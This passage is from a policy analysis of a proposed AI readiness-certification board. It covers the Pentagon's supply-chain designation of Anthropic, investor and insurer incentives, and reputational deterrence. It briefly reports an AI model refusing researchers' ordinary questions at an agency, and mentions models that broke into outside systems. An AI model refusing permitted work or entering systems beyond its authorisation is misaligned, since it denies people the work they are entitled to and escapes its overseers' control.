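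The department argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations may go ahead. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later objected that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, although weapons developers make up much of the department's supply chain. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that a company may criticise the department or decline its business, but the department can't depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses.

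A buyer with these concerns could have chosen another supplier, but the administration went much further. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

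The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law, which covers sabotage by an adversary. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority held that this law, which covers risks from "any person", does not require hostile intent. It also found that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unconnected to its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judges accepted the department's concern that Claude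 might refuse to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at another agency, which Anthropic had since worked to fix. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

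Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement.

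### A buyer whose aims differ from the charter's

The dispute does not directly test a readiness certificate, because the Pentagon objected to limits on what customers may do with a model, and none of the hypothetical certificate's five criteria contains such a limit. But a charter could contain one, and a developer that honoured it would be less likely to win some contracts. *Δq* can therefore be negative in the condition for seeking a certificate.

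Suppose that keeping the charter's promises brings a developer the hypothetical $120 million from commercial customers calculated above, but lowers its chance of winning $1 billion of military contracts, at the same margin, by 50 percentage points. It then expects to lose $150 million from the military, which leaves it $30 million worse off before it pays for any assessment. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. No court has awarded it damages based on this estimate, but even the lower figure could exceed the whole value of its $200 million agreement.

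The losses could be so large because the designation also affects private sales. A company that supplies the Pentagon may have to keep Claude out of that work, whatever it thinks of Anthropic's safety practices. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption. Some may find it simpler to use another developer's model for all their work. One powerful buyer can therefore cancel out the preferences of many smaller ones.

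A court victory would not fully solve this problem for Anthropic. The law may protect a developer from punishment for its promises, but it does not require anyone to buy from that developer. Lin, who ruled for the company on nearly every claim, noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose another AI vendor.

Even a charter without use limits might not prevent disputes with buyers. According to Mondaq, the appeals court's majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is an ordinary safeguard that a readiness board might well want, but a buyer that needs a model to follow every lawful order could regard it as a defect.

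Some evidence suggests, though, that a buyer may put up with safeguards it dislikes if the model is good enough. The military used Claude in operations against Iran even after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker, and the government has discussed working with the company on its newer model, Mythos. But such a buyer would probably also overlook a missing certificate, so a developer has more reason to build a strong model than to apply to the board.

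The government also has many buyers with different aims. Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and Amodei both signed the White House Accord. A health agency might well require a readiness certificate even if the Pentagon ignored it. The board could accommodate these differences by certifying limits on use separately from security, testing and incident reporting. The Pentagon could then demand proof that a developer's weights were safe from theft without accepting the developer's views on autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon also held one of the board's government seats, its representative should stand aside when the board considered a developer in dispute with the Pentagon.

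## Whether investors and insurers reward certified developers

A certificate could also pay for itself by lowering a developer's cost of capital. If a developer raises an amount *K* and the certificate lowers the annual return that investors demand by *Δr*, the developer saves *K* × *Δr* a year. On $30 billion, each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) saves $3 million a year. In the earlier condition, this saving is added to the profit from extra contracts.

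Investors could reward certified developers in three ways. Some might refuse to own shares in uncertified developers, so that those developers had to pay more for capital. Others might accept a lower return from certified developers because they care about safety. Investors who care only about money might favour certified developers if they thought the certificate made an expensive accident less likely.

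### Refusing to hold uncertified developers

When an investor sells shares on the stock market, the company loses no money, because the shares pass to someone else. The sale affects the company only if the buyer demands a lower price. The company then raises less from each new share it issues, so its cost of capital (the return it must offer investors) goes up and some projects stop being worthwhile.

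Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how large this effect is. The two finance professors compare a market in which everyone will hold any share with one in which some investors refuse to hold "dirty" companies. The gap this opens between the cost of capital of the excluded companies and that of the rest is approximately

*Δr* ≈ *M* × *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

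*M* is the extra return investors expect from shares over a safe asset, *V* is the excluded companies' share of the market's value, and *γ* is the share of wealth held by investors who refuse to own those companies. *ρ* is the correlation between the returns of the excluded companies and those of the other companies. If *ρ* is close to 1, the two groups' shares rise and fall together, so the remaining investors will swap one for the other at almost the same price.

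Berk and van Binsbergen set *M* at 6%, *V* at 27%, *γ* at 2% and *ρ* at 0.93 for the American stock market, and got a gap of 0.44 basis points. The last column below applies their results to a hypothetical developer raising $30 billion.

| Assumptions | Gap in the cost of capital | Extra cost on $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of wealth refuses | 0.44 basis points | $1.3 million a year |
| 2% refuses; excluded companies are 18% of the market, with a correlation of 0.8 | 0.79 basis points | $2.4 million a year |
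| A third of wealth refuses; otherwise as in the first row | 10.6 basis points | $32 million a year |

The cost of capital would rise by a percentage point only if investors with more than 80% of all wealth refused to invest. Berk and van Binsbergen also checked how share prices changed when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible American companies. Prices rose by about 0.24% when a company joined, too little to distinguish from chance.

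Economists still disagree about this, and some studies have found larger differences in the cost of capital between polluting and cleaner companies. A frontier developer is also harder to replace in a portfolio than a quarter of the stock market. Suppose an uncertified developer makes up 2% of the market, its shares have a correlation of only 0.6 with the rest, and they are twice as volatile as the market, which multiplies the effect by four. If a third of investors refused to hold it, the gap in the cost of capital would be about 15 basis points, or $45 million a year on $30 billion. That would nearly cover the $50 million that assessment and safeguards cost in the earlier example. If only 2% refused, the gap would be less than $2 million a year.

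The formula describes a stock market with many buyers. In a private funding round, few investors can supply billions of dollars, so a developer might struggle to replace one that refuses. But the refusal would have little effect if other investors saw it as an opportunity. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that withholding money from a profitable project rarely stops it, because plenty of other investors will fund it.

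They recommend that investors keep their shares and vote. In an interview with Stanford's business school, Berk said that shareholders often don't need a majority to replace a company's managers (Gelfand 2021, *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*). A readiness certificate would give these shareholders something specific to vote for, such as a resolution that the company apply for one. This would work poorly at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

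### Accepting a lower return from certified ones

Some investors accept lower returns for a social purpose. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) found that venture capital funds with a social or environmental goal as well as a profit goal earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than ordinary venture funds. Based on investors' choices between funds, it estimates that investors knowingly gave up 2.5 to 3.7 points. Foundations, development organisations and public pension funds were among the most willing to do this. Investors under strict legal duties to seek returns, such as American company pension plans, were less willing.

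A discount of that size would matter far more than a boycott. If investors supplied $1.5 billion of a $30 billion round on those terms, the developer would save between $37 million and $56 million a year. It would need to raise that money separately, for example through a loan, because investors who buy the same shares in the same round normally pay the same price.

Berk and van Binsbergen also think this kind of investment has more effect, provided it pays for something that would not otherwise happen. A developer might want stronger protection for its model weights but find that the protection would never earn back its cost. An investor willing to accept a low return could finance that work and make the certificate a condition of the loan. Money added to the company's general budget would not ensure any new protection, since the developer could spend it on a larger training run and apply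 for the certificate with safeguards it already had.

There is probably not enough of this money. The estimates come from venture funds with a declared social purpose, while a frontier developer's investors mostly want to own part of a very valuable company.

### Pricing the risk of an accident

Investors who want only profit should care about accidents that could cost them money. If a certified developer had a 2% chance each year of an accident that cost its shareholders $20 billion, and an uncertified one had a 3% chance, the certified developer's shareholders would have expected losses $200 million a year lower. To act on this, investors have to believe that the certificate lowers the risk and know roughly by how much.

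Reframe Venture, a group that works with venture capitalists on responsible investment, surveyed 56 of them between September 2025 and February 2026 and published the results as *Responsible AI: The VC Perspective*. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% of respondents believed companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83% of those with more than five years' experience.

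Far fewer could tell which companies these were. Oliver Nixon, the survey's lead researcher, reports in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good. About 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house, although 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance (ESG) questions in general. The institutions that invest in venture funds can't make up for this. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* found that they tend to rely on the fund managers' knowledge of AI, while recognising that they can't properly evaluate those managers.

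The survey probably exaggerates how much investors care. Reframe Venture recruited respondents through an open call in its newsletter, whose readers are probably already interested in the subject, and had so far received 50 of the 100 replies it hoped for. Respondents also gave opinions about what makes companies succeed, but Reframe Venture did not check how those companies performed or whether anyone had paid more for a responsible one. In June 2026 the trade body UK Private Capital (2026) noted that the language of responsible investing was less prominent at an industry gathering than talk of returns and resilience, though it argued that the need for AI governance had grown.

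Still, the gap between the 73% and the 14% is the best argument for a certificate in this market. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite the survey to argue that investors cannot price a quality they cannot evaluate. They add that publishing more information can backfire, because a developer that documents its weaknesses helps competitors and people who want to sue it, while a rival that stays silent avoids these risks. An assessor could examine those weaknesses confidentially and give investors a result they could use.

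However, the certificate might be too coarse to guide investors, because it wouldn't show which of two certified developers was safer. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, so even a perfectly informed investor would ignore any harm beyond what would bankrupt the company.

### What became of the venture firms' promises in 2023

In October 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of venture investors and technology executives, was preparing a voluntary charter of safeguards for AI startups with advice from the US Commerce Department. Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use*, reported that signatories would agree to disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and make any improvements that followed.

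The coalition launched the non-binding commitments that November with 35 investment firms, including General Catalyst, Bain Capital, Insight Partners and Lux Capital. Startups were to build company-wide support for responsible AI, forecast risks and benefits, and "audit and test to ensure product safety", according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*. The coalition's director, Gaurab Bansal, hoped that founders and investors would watch whether the other side followed through.

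Other investors rejected the idea at once. Marc Andreessen, whose firm is among the largest backers of AI startups, posted "Absolutely not", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023).

There seems to be no public list of the startups that adopted the commitments, and no signatory appears to have announced that it refused to fund a startup that ignored them. Some firms may have used the commitments privately when deciding what to fund. But founders and investors were poorly placed to police each other, because both lose if a startup they own is found to have broken its promises. Reframe Venture's survey, more than two years later, suggests that most venture firms would also have had trouble recognising a breach.

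### A label that attracted money

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a much larger charter for investors, did bring its signatories a commercial reward. Launched in 2006 with United Nations support, the PRI commits fund managers to consider ESG issues when they choose investments and to use their influence as owners. By 2020 it had more than 2,300 signatories, which together managed over $120 trillion.

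Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, studied active American mutual funds whose managers had signed. Active funds choose their own shares, so they can change what they own. Over the six quarters after signing, the flow of money into these funds increased by 4.9% a quarter. An earlier study had found a smaller increase, about 1.1% a quarter, for top-rated funds. Kim and Yoon caution that their method cannot isolate the effect of signing as well as that study isolated the effect of ratings.

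Kim and Yoon calculated each fund's average ESG score with data from three rating firms and found no improvement on any of them. Signatories did not replace low-scoring companies with high-scoring ones, and the companies they kept did not improve either. The exception was funds that pick shares by computer model, which improved slightly by buying companies with high scores. Signatories also voted with company managers on social issues more often than before.

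Kim and Yoon found no evidence that signatories were already better than other funds before they signed, which would have left them less room to improve. They could not observe whether funds pressed companies for changes in private. However, Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2023) found in *Green Tilts* that PRI signatories held greener portfolios than other institutions. They studied institutional investors generally, including banks and pension funds, so signatories as a group may be greener even though active mutual funds did not change when they signed.

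The PRI had little power to correct this, or made little use of it. Signing required a declaration, a small annual fee and a public report. From 2018 signatories also needed a responsible investment policy covering more than half their assets, staff to carry it out and senior managers accountable for it. A signatory that fell short had two years to improve before the PRI could remove it. The PRI removed no signatories during the years Kim and Yoon studied, and announced its first removals in September 2020.

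Clients who cannot examine a fund's whole portfolio apparently do respond to a label, so AI investors might respond to a readiness certificate too. But the funds' clients rewarded the signature without checking what followed it. If AI investors did the same, a developer that didn't keep its commitments would profit from its certificate until the board withdrew it. The usefulness of the reward therefore depends on the board's willingness to withdraw certificates.

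### Whether the leading developers need cheaper capital

Investors have more influence over a startup that will run out of money in six months than over the leading developers. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking terms that would let it raise $30 billion by giving up only about 2% of the company, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus described plans that were at least as ambitious. These were only plans, but companies that can plan on such terms do not depend on the small group of investors who would give up returns for safety.

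AI developers need a great deal of money at particular moments, and investors have the most influence just before they invest. A group about to supply $30 billion could make half of it depend on the developer getting a certificate within a year. The threat to withhold that half would be credible only if no one else was ready to supply it. Once the company's shares are publicly traded, an unhappy investor can do little more than vote or sell, and selling has only a weak effect, as Berk and van Binsbergen describe.

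Lenders keep their influence for longer because a loan contract can change the interest rate after the money is lent. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data centre and agrees to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest if it loses its certificate. Losing it would then cost $25 million a year, whatever other lenders thought. This penalty is dependable but small next to the $500 million that releasing a model early was worth in the earlier example. Shareholders might add a larger penalty by selling after a scandal, but that would depend on reputation.

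### What a certificate could do for an insurer

An insurer has a direct interest in a developer's conduct, as the Institute for Law and AI's case for compulsory insurance assumes. Unlike an investor, it gains nothing if the developer beats its competitors. A certificate could give insurers some of the information they lack.

A certificate could lower a developer's insurance premium. Suppose a policy pays up to $500 million, and the chance each year of a claim for the full amount is 4% for an uncertified developer and 2% for a certified one. The insurer must collect at least $20 million from the uncertified developer and $10 million from the certified one, before its own costs. The certificate saves the developer $10 million, which is not enough to pay for $50 million of assessment and safeguards.

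An insurer could instead refuse to cover uncertified developers at all. This would be a much stronger incentive if large customers required their suppliers to be insured, because a developer without a certificate would then lose contracts as well as cover. The customers would not have to understand AI safety or even know that the certificate existed.

Insurers have pushed their customers toward safety before. In the nineteenth century, when steam boilers often exploded, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected the boilers it insured. Owners could not easily ignore its inspectors, because the company would pay for an explosion. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which faults were dangerous, but nobody has comparable records for stolen model weights or for models that break into other companies' systems.

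### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the nearest thing to an insurance-backed certificate for AI. It is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as handling a customer's refund. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents, published it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Applicants must have the required policies and controls, and testers also attack the agent itself, for example to see whether it leaks data or makes up answers. AIUC-1 therefore requires more direct evidence of performance than ISO/IEC 42001.

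ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, obtained the certificate in early 2026 together with insurance for its voice agents. This is a sensible use of certification, because a company that uses an agent to answer customers' calls wants to know who will pay if the agent makes a false promise.

AIUC-1 certifies an agent that a business sells or uses, so it would not replace a readiness certificate. A company can build such an agent on another developer's model and have it certified without anyone checking how that developer guards its weights or whether a safety officer can stop a training run. Having one company write the standard and arrange the insurance may also create a conflict of interest. The company has good reason to be strict if it bears a large part of the losses, but if other insurers bear them and it earns a fee on each policy, it may prefer to certify more agents.

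### What insurers exclude

Many insurers would rather avoid covering AI than inspect it. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. These clauses could increase demand for certificates, because a business that loses its ordinary cover may look for a special AI policy with conditions attached, though it might also go without cover.

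Older exclusions also limit what insurers pay for. Liability policies generally don't cover harm that the policyholder intended, and since 2023 cyber insurers in the Lloyd's of London market have had to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks. Foreign governments are among the most likely thieves of a frontier model's weights, so an insurer might have little reason to care how well a developer protects the weights from them.

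### Fast enforcement and very large losses

Insurers can act much sooner than courts. A lawsuit over an accident may take years, but liability policies usually renew every year, and an insurer can require a developer to fix a weak control before renewal. If a developer hides a problem by making a false statement in its application, the insurer may also be able to cancel the policy or refuse a claim. This would help deter deliberate cheating, which a moderate-assurance audit might miss.

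The policy could also make cover depend directly on the certificate. If the board suspended the certificate after a model entered an outside system, the developer might have 30 days to restore it or lose cover for new incidents. The policy should still cover harm that had already happened, because otherwise victims would lose their compensation just when the developer's failure came to light.

Lower premiums can reward developers for preventing losses that an insurer can afford, but they do much less for larger losses. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $1 million. A safeguard that halved the risk for $20 million a year would be well worth having, because it would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year. But it would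 reduce the premium by only about $500,000, so neither the insurer nor the developer would save enough to pay for it.

A higher limit would help, but insurers have reason to keep limits low. They normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year. Thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

Nuclear power has a similar problem, which American reactor operators partly address by sharing the cost of any accident that exceeds one operator's insurance. Frontier developers could set up a common fund like this, which would give each a financial reason to care whether its rivals were certified. But the fund would also have a limit, and the harms that worry developers most could exceed it.

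## When reputation deters and when it does not

Extra sales and cheaper capital give a developer a reason to keep its promises only if it could lose them by breaking those promises. The fourth premise is that others detect a broken promise and punish it, and the fifth is that the developer loses more from the punishment than it gained by breaking the promise. The earlier condition, that *p* × *L* must exceed *G*, does not specify the size of the loss, *L*. For a company that expects to stay in business, most of *L* is future income.

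### The condition for keeping a promise

Suppose good standing is worth *V* a year to a developer, and keeping its promises costs *c* a year. If the developer breaks them for a year, it saves *c*, but with probability *p* others find out and it permanently loses its good standing from the next year on. Let *d* be the weight the developer gives to next year's money. If *d* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

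A developer that keeps its promises earns *V* − *c* a year. From next year onwards, that income is worth *d*(*V* − *c*) + *d*²(*V* − *c*) + …, which adds up to *d*(*V* − *c*)/(1 − *d*). This sum is *L*, and the gain *G* is the saved cost *c*. Compliance therefore pays if

*c* ≤ *p* × *d*(*V* − *c*)/(1 − *d*)

which rearranges to

*c* ≤ *V* × *dp*/(1 − *d* + *dp*)

The same condition applies to a developer that plans to cheat every year until someone catches it. The last column below sets *V* at $120 million, the extra profit from certification in the earlier hypothetical.

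| Weight on next year (*d*) | Chance of detection each year (*p*) | Highest cost worth paying | If *V* is $120 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82*V* | $98 million |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47*V* | $57 million |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09*V* | $11 million |

If keeping its promises costs $50 million a year, the developer keeps them in the first two cases and breaks them in the third. Even a one-in-ten annual chance of detection can deter a patient developer, because over ten years of cheating it would have about a 65% chance of getting caught.

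Some promises cost little to keep in most years but a great deal in one. Suppose a developer with a *d* of 0.9 earns $70 million a year from good standing after costs, which makes its future good standing worth $630 million, and could gain $500 million by releasing a model early. If detection is certain, it makes more money by waiting. If the chance of detection is only 50%, the expected loss is $315 million and it makes more by releasing the model. Everyone would notice if the developer released a model before the assessor had finished, but only someone with inside access could find out if it secretly cut its own tests short to meet a release date.

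### A race that may end soon

The weight *d* depends on both the developer's impatience and the chance that it will still need a good reputation next year. At an interest rate of 10%, *d* is about 0.91 if the developer sees no end to the race. If it sees a 45% chance that the race will end within a year and that it will then no longer need anyone's trust, *d* falls to 0.5. If it were certain of this, *d* would be zero, and no threat to its reputation would deter it.

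A developer might expect such an end because it thinks the first company to build a sufficiently capable model will gain a lead nobody can close. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, called the case for a definite finish line speculative in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They thought AI development might instead be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other. They also pointed out that being first may be worth less than people assume, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

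A perpetual race would keep *d* high, which helps deterrence. But Askell and colleagues note that companies would still have reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small, so the gain from a breach could stay large too. Deterrence also depends on what the developer believes. A chief executive who is convinced that the next two years will decide everything will give little weight to the company's reputation in year five, even if that conviction is wrong.

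### Forgiving customers and captive ones

The condition assumes that a developer caught breaking its promises loses its good standing permanently. In practice, customers and boards eventually overlook a breach. If a breach costs the developer only one year of good standing, the condition becomes *c* ≤ *V* × *dp*/(1 + *dp*). In the most favourable case in the table, the highest cost worth paying then falls from 0.82*V* to 0.31*V*, or $37 million, so a developer with costs of $50 million would now break its promises.

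A readiness board could hardly make the punishment permanent, though, because a developer that had lost its certificate for good would have no reason to repair its safeguards. A fixed minimum suspension for deliberate breaches, say three years, might be a reasonable compromise, provided the board kept to it when a large developer asked for an exception.

The condition also assumes that customers can leave. A bank that has built its software around one model may need months to change supplier, and a customer that gives up the strongest model has to use a weaker one. If only a third of the business that depends on good standing would leave, the developer risks only a third of *V*. Even in the favourable case, reputation could then enforce a commitment only if keeping it costs no more than 0.27*V*.

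### What polluters lose

Other industries provide evidence of how large reputational penalties are. Economists usually estimate these penalties with event studies, which measure how much more value a company's shares lost around the news of its misconduct than the market's movement would predict. They then subtract fines, compensation and similar costs. The rest is the reputational loss, or at least investors' estimate of it.

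Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to American companies that broke environmental rules. They concluded that legal penalties discipline polluters and that reputation contributes little. The figures here come from the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, which has the same title. The sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with data on fines for 148 of them. The first report of an allegation lowered the company's share value by 1.69% on average. But in the cases with penalty data, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while its shares fell by an average of only 0.62%, which left no loss to attribute to reputation. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, but this estimate was too uncertain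 to distinguish from zero.

Some of the same researchers had earlier got a very different result for fraud. Lost reputation made up more than 90% of what companies lost when they defrauded the people they did business with.

Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, explain the difference with the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream suffer, but they don't buy from the company, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. The company's customers could, but they have little reason to, because their metal parts are as good as before. Lott and colleagues also discuss the opposite view, that customers may leave because they suspect a company that falsifies its pollution records of cutting corners on its products, or because they care about river pollution.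 Both effects are plausible, but they were too small to detect in the data.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) reproduced the original result in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and found that reputational penalties were also insignificant on average in more recent cases. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market values. Wehrly also worked on the original study, so the newer one is not fully independent. Mirova cautions that the original sample came from a single newspaper and therefore leans toward newsworthy violations, although that bias should, if anything, have made reputational losses easier to find.

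### What British financial firms lose

News of misconduct often comes out over several years, as rumours, charges and lawsuits, so researchers measuring the fall in a company's share price can miss part of it or include the effect of other news. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids much of this problem by using British enforcement announcements. Between 2001 and early 2011, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only when it was finished, together with the fine and any compensation. Private lawsuits rarely followed, so investors learned nearly everything on one day.

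Armour and colleagues began with 341 cases. They kept those involving listed companies or their subsidiaries, and dropped any in which the news had leaked, the compensation amount was unclear, or other news about the company came out at the same time. This left 40 cases. In 26, the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage policies. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for example by neglecting rules against money laundering or trading in a way that distorted the market.

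| Average, as a share of the firm's market value | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None detected |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation together. Only firms that had harmed customers or investors suffered a measurable reputational loss, even though regulators fined firms that harmed outsiders more heavily relative to their size. Investors evidently cared less about the fine than about whether the firm's own customers had reason to leave.

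The firms might also have lost value because they had to give up a profitable practice. Armour and colleagues tested this by separating misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as misleading advertising, from misconduct that did not, such as carelessness with clients' confidential information. The losses did not differ significantly between the two types, which supports the view that they were reputational. Larger firms lost a smaller share of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them.

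The sample had only 40 cases, 14 of which involved outsiders, so a modest penalty for harming outsiders could have gone undetected. Most of the firms were financial companies, which depend on trust more than many other companies do. Still, the result agrees with the American studies of pollution and fraud, which covered different industries and had much larger samples.

### Harm to people who are not customers

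Most of the hypothetical certificate's criteria are meant to prevent harm to victims who may never have bought anything from the developer. Such victims include a company whose network the developer's model breaks into, or people whom a terrorist attacks with a weapon that the model helped to design. The studies found no clear reputational penalty for this kind of harm.

The size of the reputational penalty depends heavily on who is harmed. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking, a reputational loss of 2.31% would be about $32 billion, far more than the $500 million gain from an early release in the example. If the developer had harmed only outsiders, the same study's best estimate of the loss would be zero. The $32 billion figure is only a rough illustration, because every firm in the study was worth far less than $1.4 trillion and the larger firms lost a smaller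 share of their value.

Askell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from economic theory. Companies have too little reason to prevent harm to people who do not buy their products, because the companies do not bear those people's losses. They give the example of a faulty car brake, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver.

Lawmakers can impose heavier penalties where reputation is a weak deterrent, but a voluntary scheme has no fines to raise. Armour and colleagues argued in a VoxEU article that fines for harming outsiders should be much larger than fines for harming customers. Regulators in their sample had moved only slightly in that direction.

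A certification board can try to turn harm to outsiders into a problem for customers. Suppose a hospital's own rules require it to buy from certified developers. If thieves copy a developer's weights and the board suspends its certificate, the hospital has to find another supplier, even if the theft did its patients no harm. The hospital therefore has a selfish reason to prefer developers that guard their weights. Insurance that depends on the certificate would work the same way. The penalty comes from the purchasing rule, so it lasts only as long as buyers keep the rule.

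A breach may also reveal something about the developer's honesty. If a company lied to its assessor about a test, a bank could reasonably wonder what else the company lies about. This is the most promising way for reputation alone to punish a breach that harms only outsiders, but it requires proof of a lie. A developer that tried and failed to secure its weights would look unlucky or incompetent, not dishonest. Polluters that falsified records should have suffered from the same suspicion, but on average the studies found no sign that polluters suffered from it.

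### Responsible Care

Sometimes the public doesn't distinguish between companies, and one firm's accident damages all their reputations. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the disaster and several other well-publicised events hurt the American chemical industry's reputation, and the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

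The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. The association required all its members, about 180 firms by the time of the study, to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Nash finds that such codes arise in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or untrustworthy. AI companies have begun to draft common standards in similar circumstances, after their models hacked outside systems.

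The codes required certain activities but left the results to each firm. The pollution code, for instance, called for ongoing reductions in waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive, and nobody outside the firm had to verify it. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited the penalties competitors could agree to impose on each other.

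There were reasons to think this might work anyway. Executives met often, and explaining poor results to peers is embarrassing. Companies could learn better methods from each other, and some of these methods also saved money. Managers might come to see protecting a plant's neighbours as part of their job.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members and concluded that opportunism could overcome these pressures and that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. They describe how membership can act as a smokescreen. If every company follows the same code on paper, outsiders find it harder to identify the careless ones, and a company that has an accident can cite its membership as evidence that it took care. The programme could therefore attract firms with something to hide, as the TRUSTe seal did. In *Policing Pollution*, a 1994 report for Australia's Criminology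 Research Council, Cunningham had also found that collective action problems weakened Responsible Care.

Shared reputation can weaken deterrence. If an accident costs each of six developers $1 billion in lost trust, the one that caused it bears only a sixth of the damage. Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when an industry's self-regulation fails, all its members often share the damage, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others.

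The other five developers have a reason to stop the careless one before an accident. But if they discover a breach that nobody else knows of, exposing it could reduce the trust they share, so they may prefer to raise it privately with the offender. This might well fix the problem, but customers would not learn whom to avoid, and the offender would learn that other developers keep breaches within the industry. A board that includes developers should therefore require any member that learns of a serious breach to report it to the assessor.

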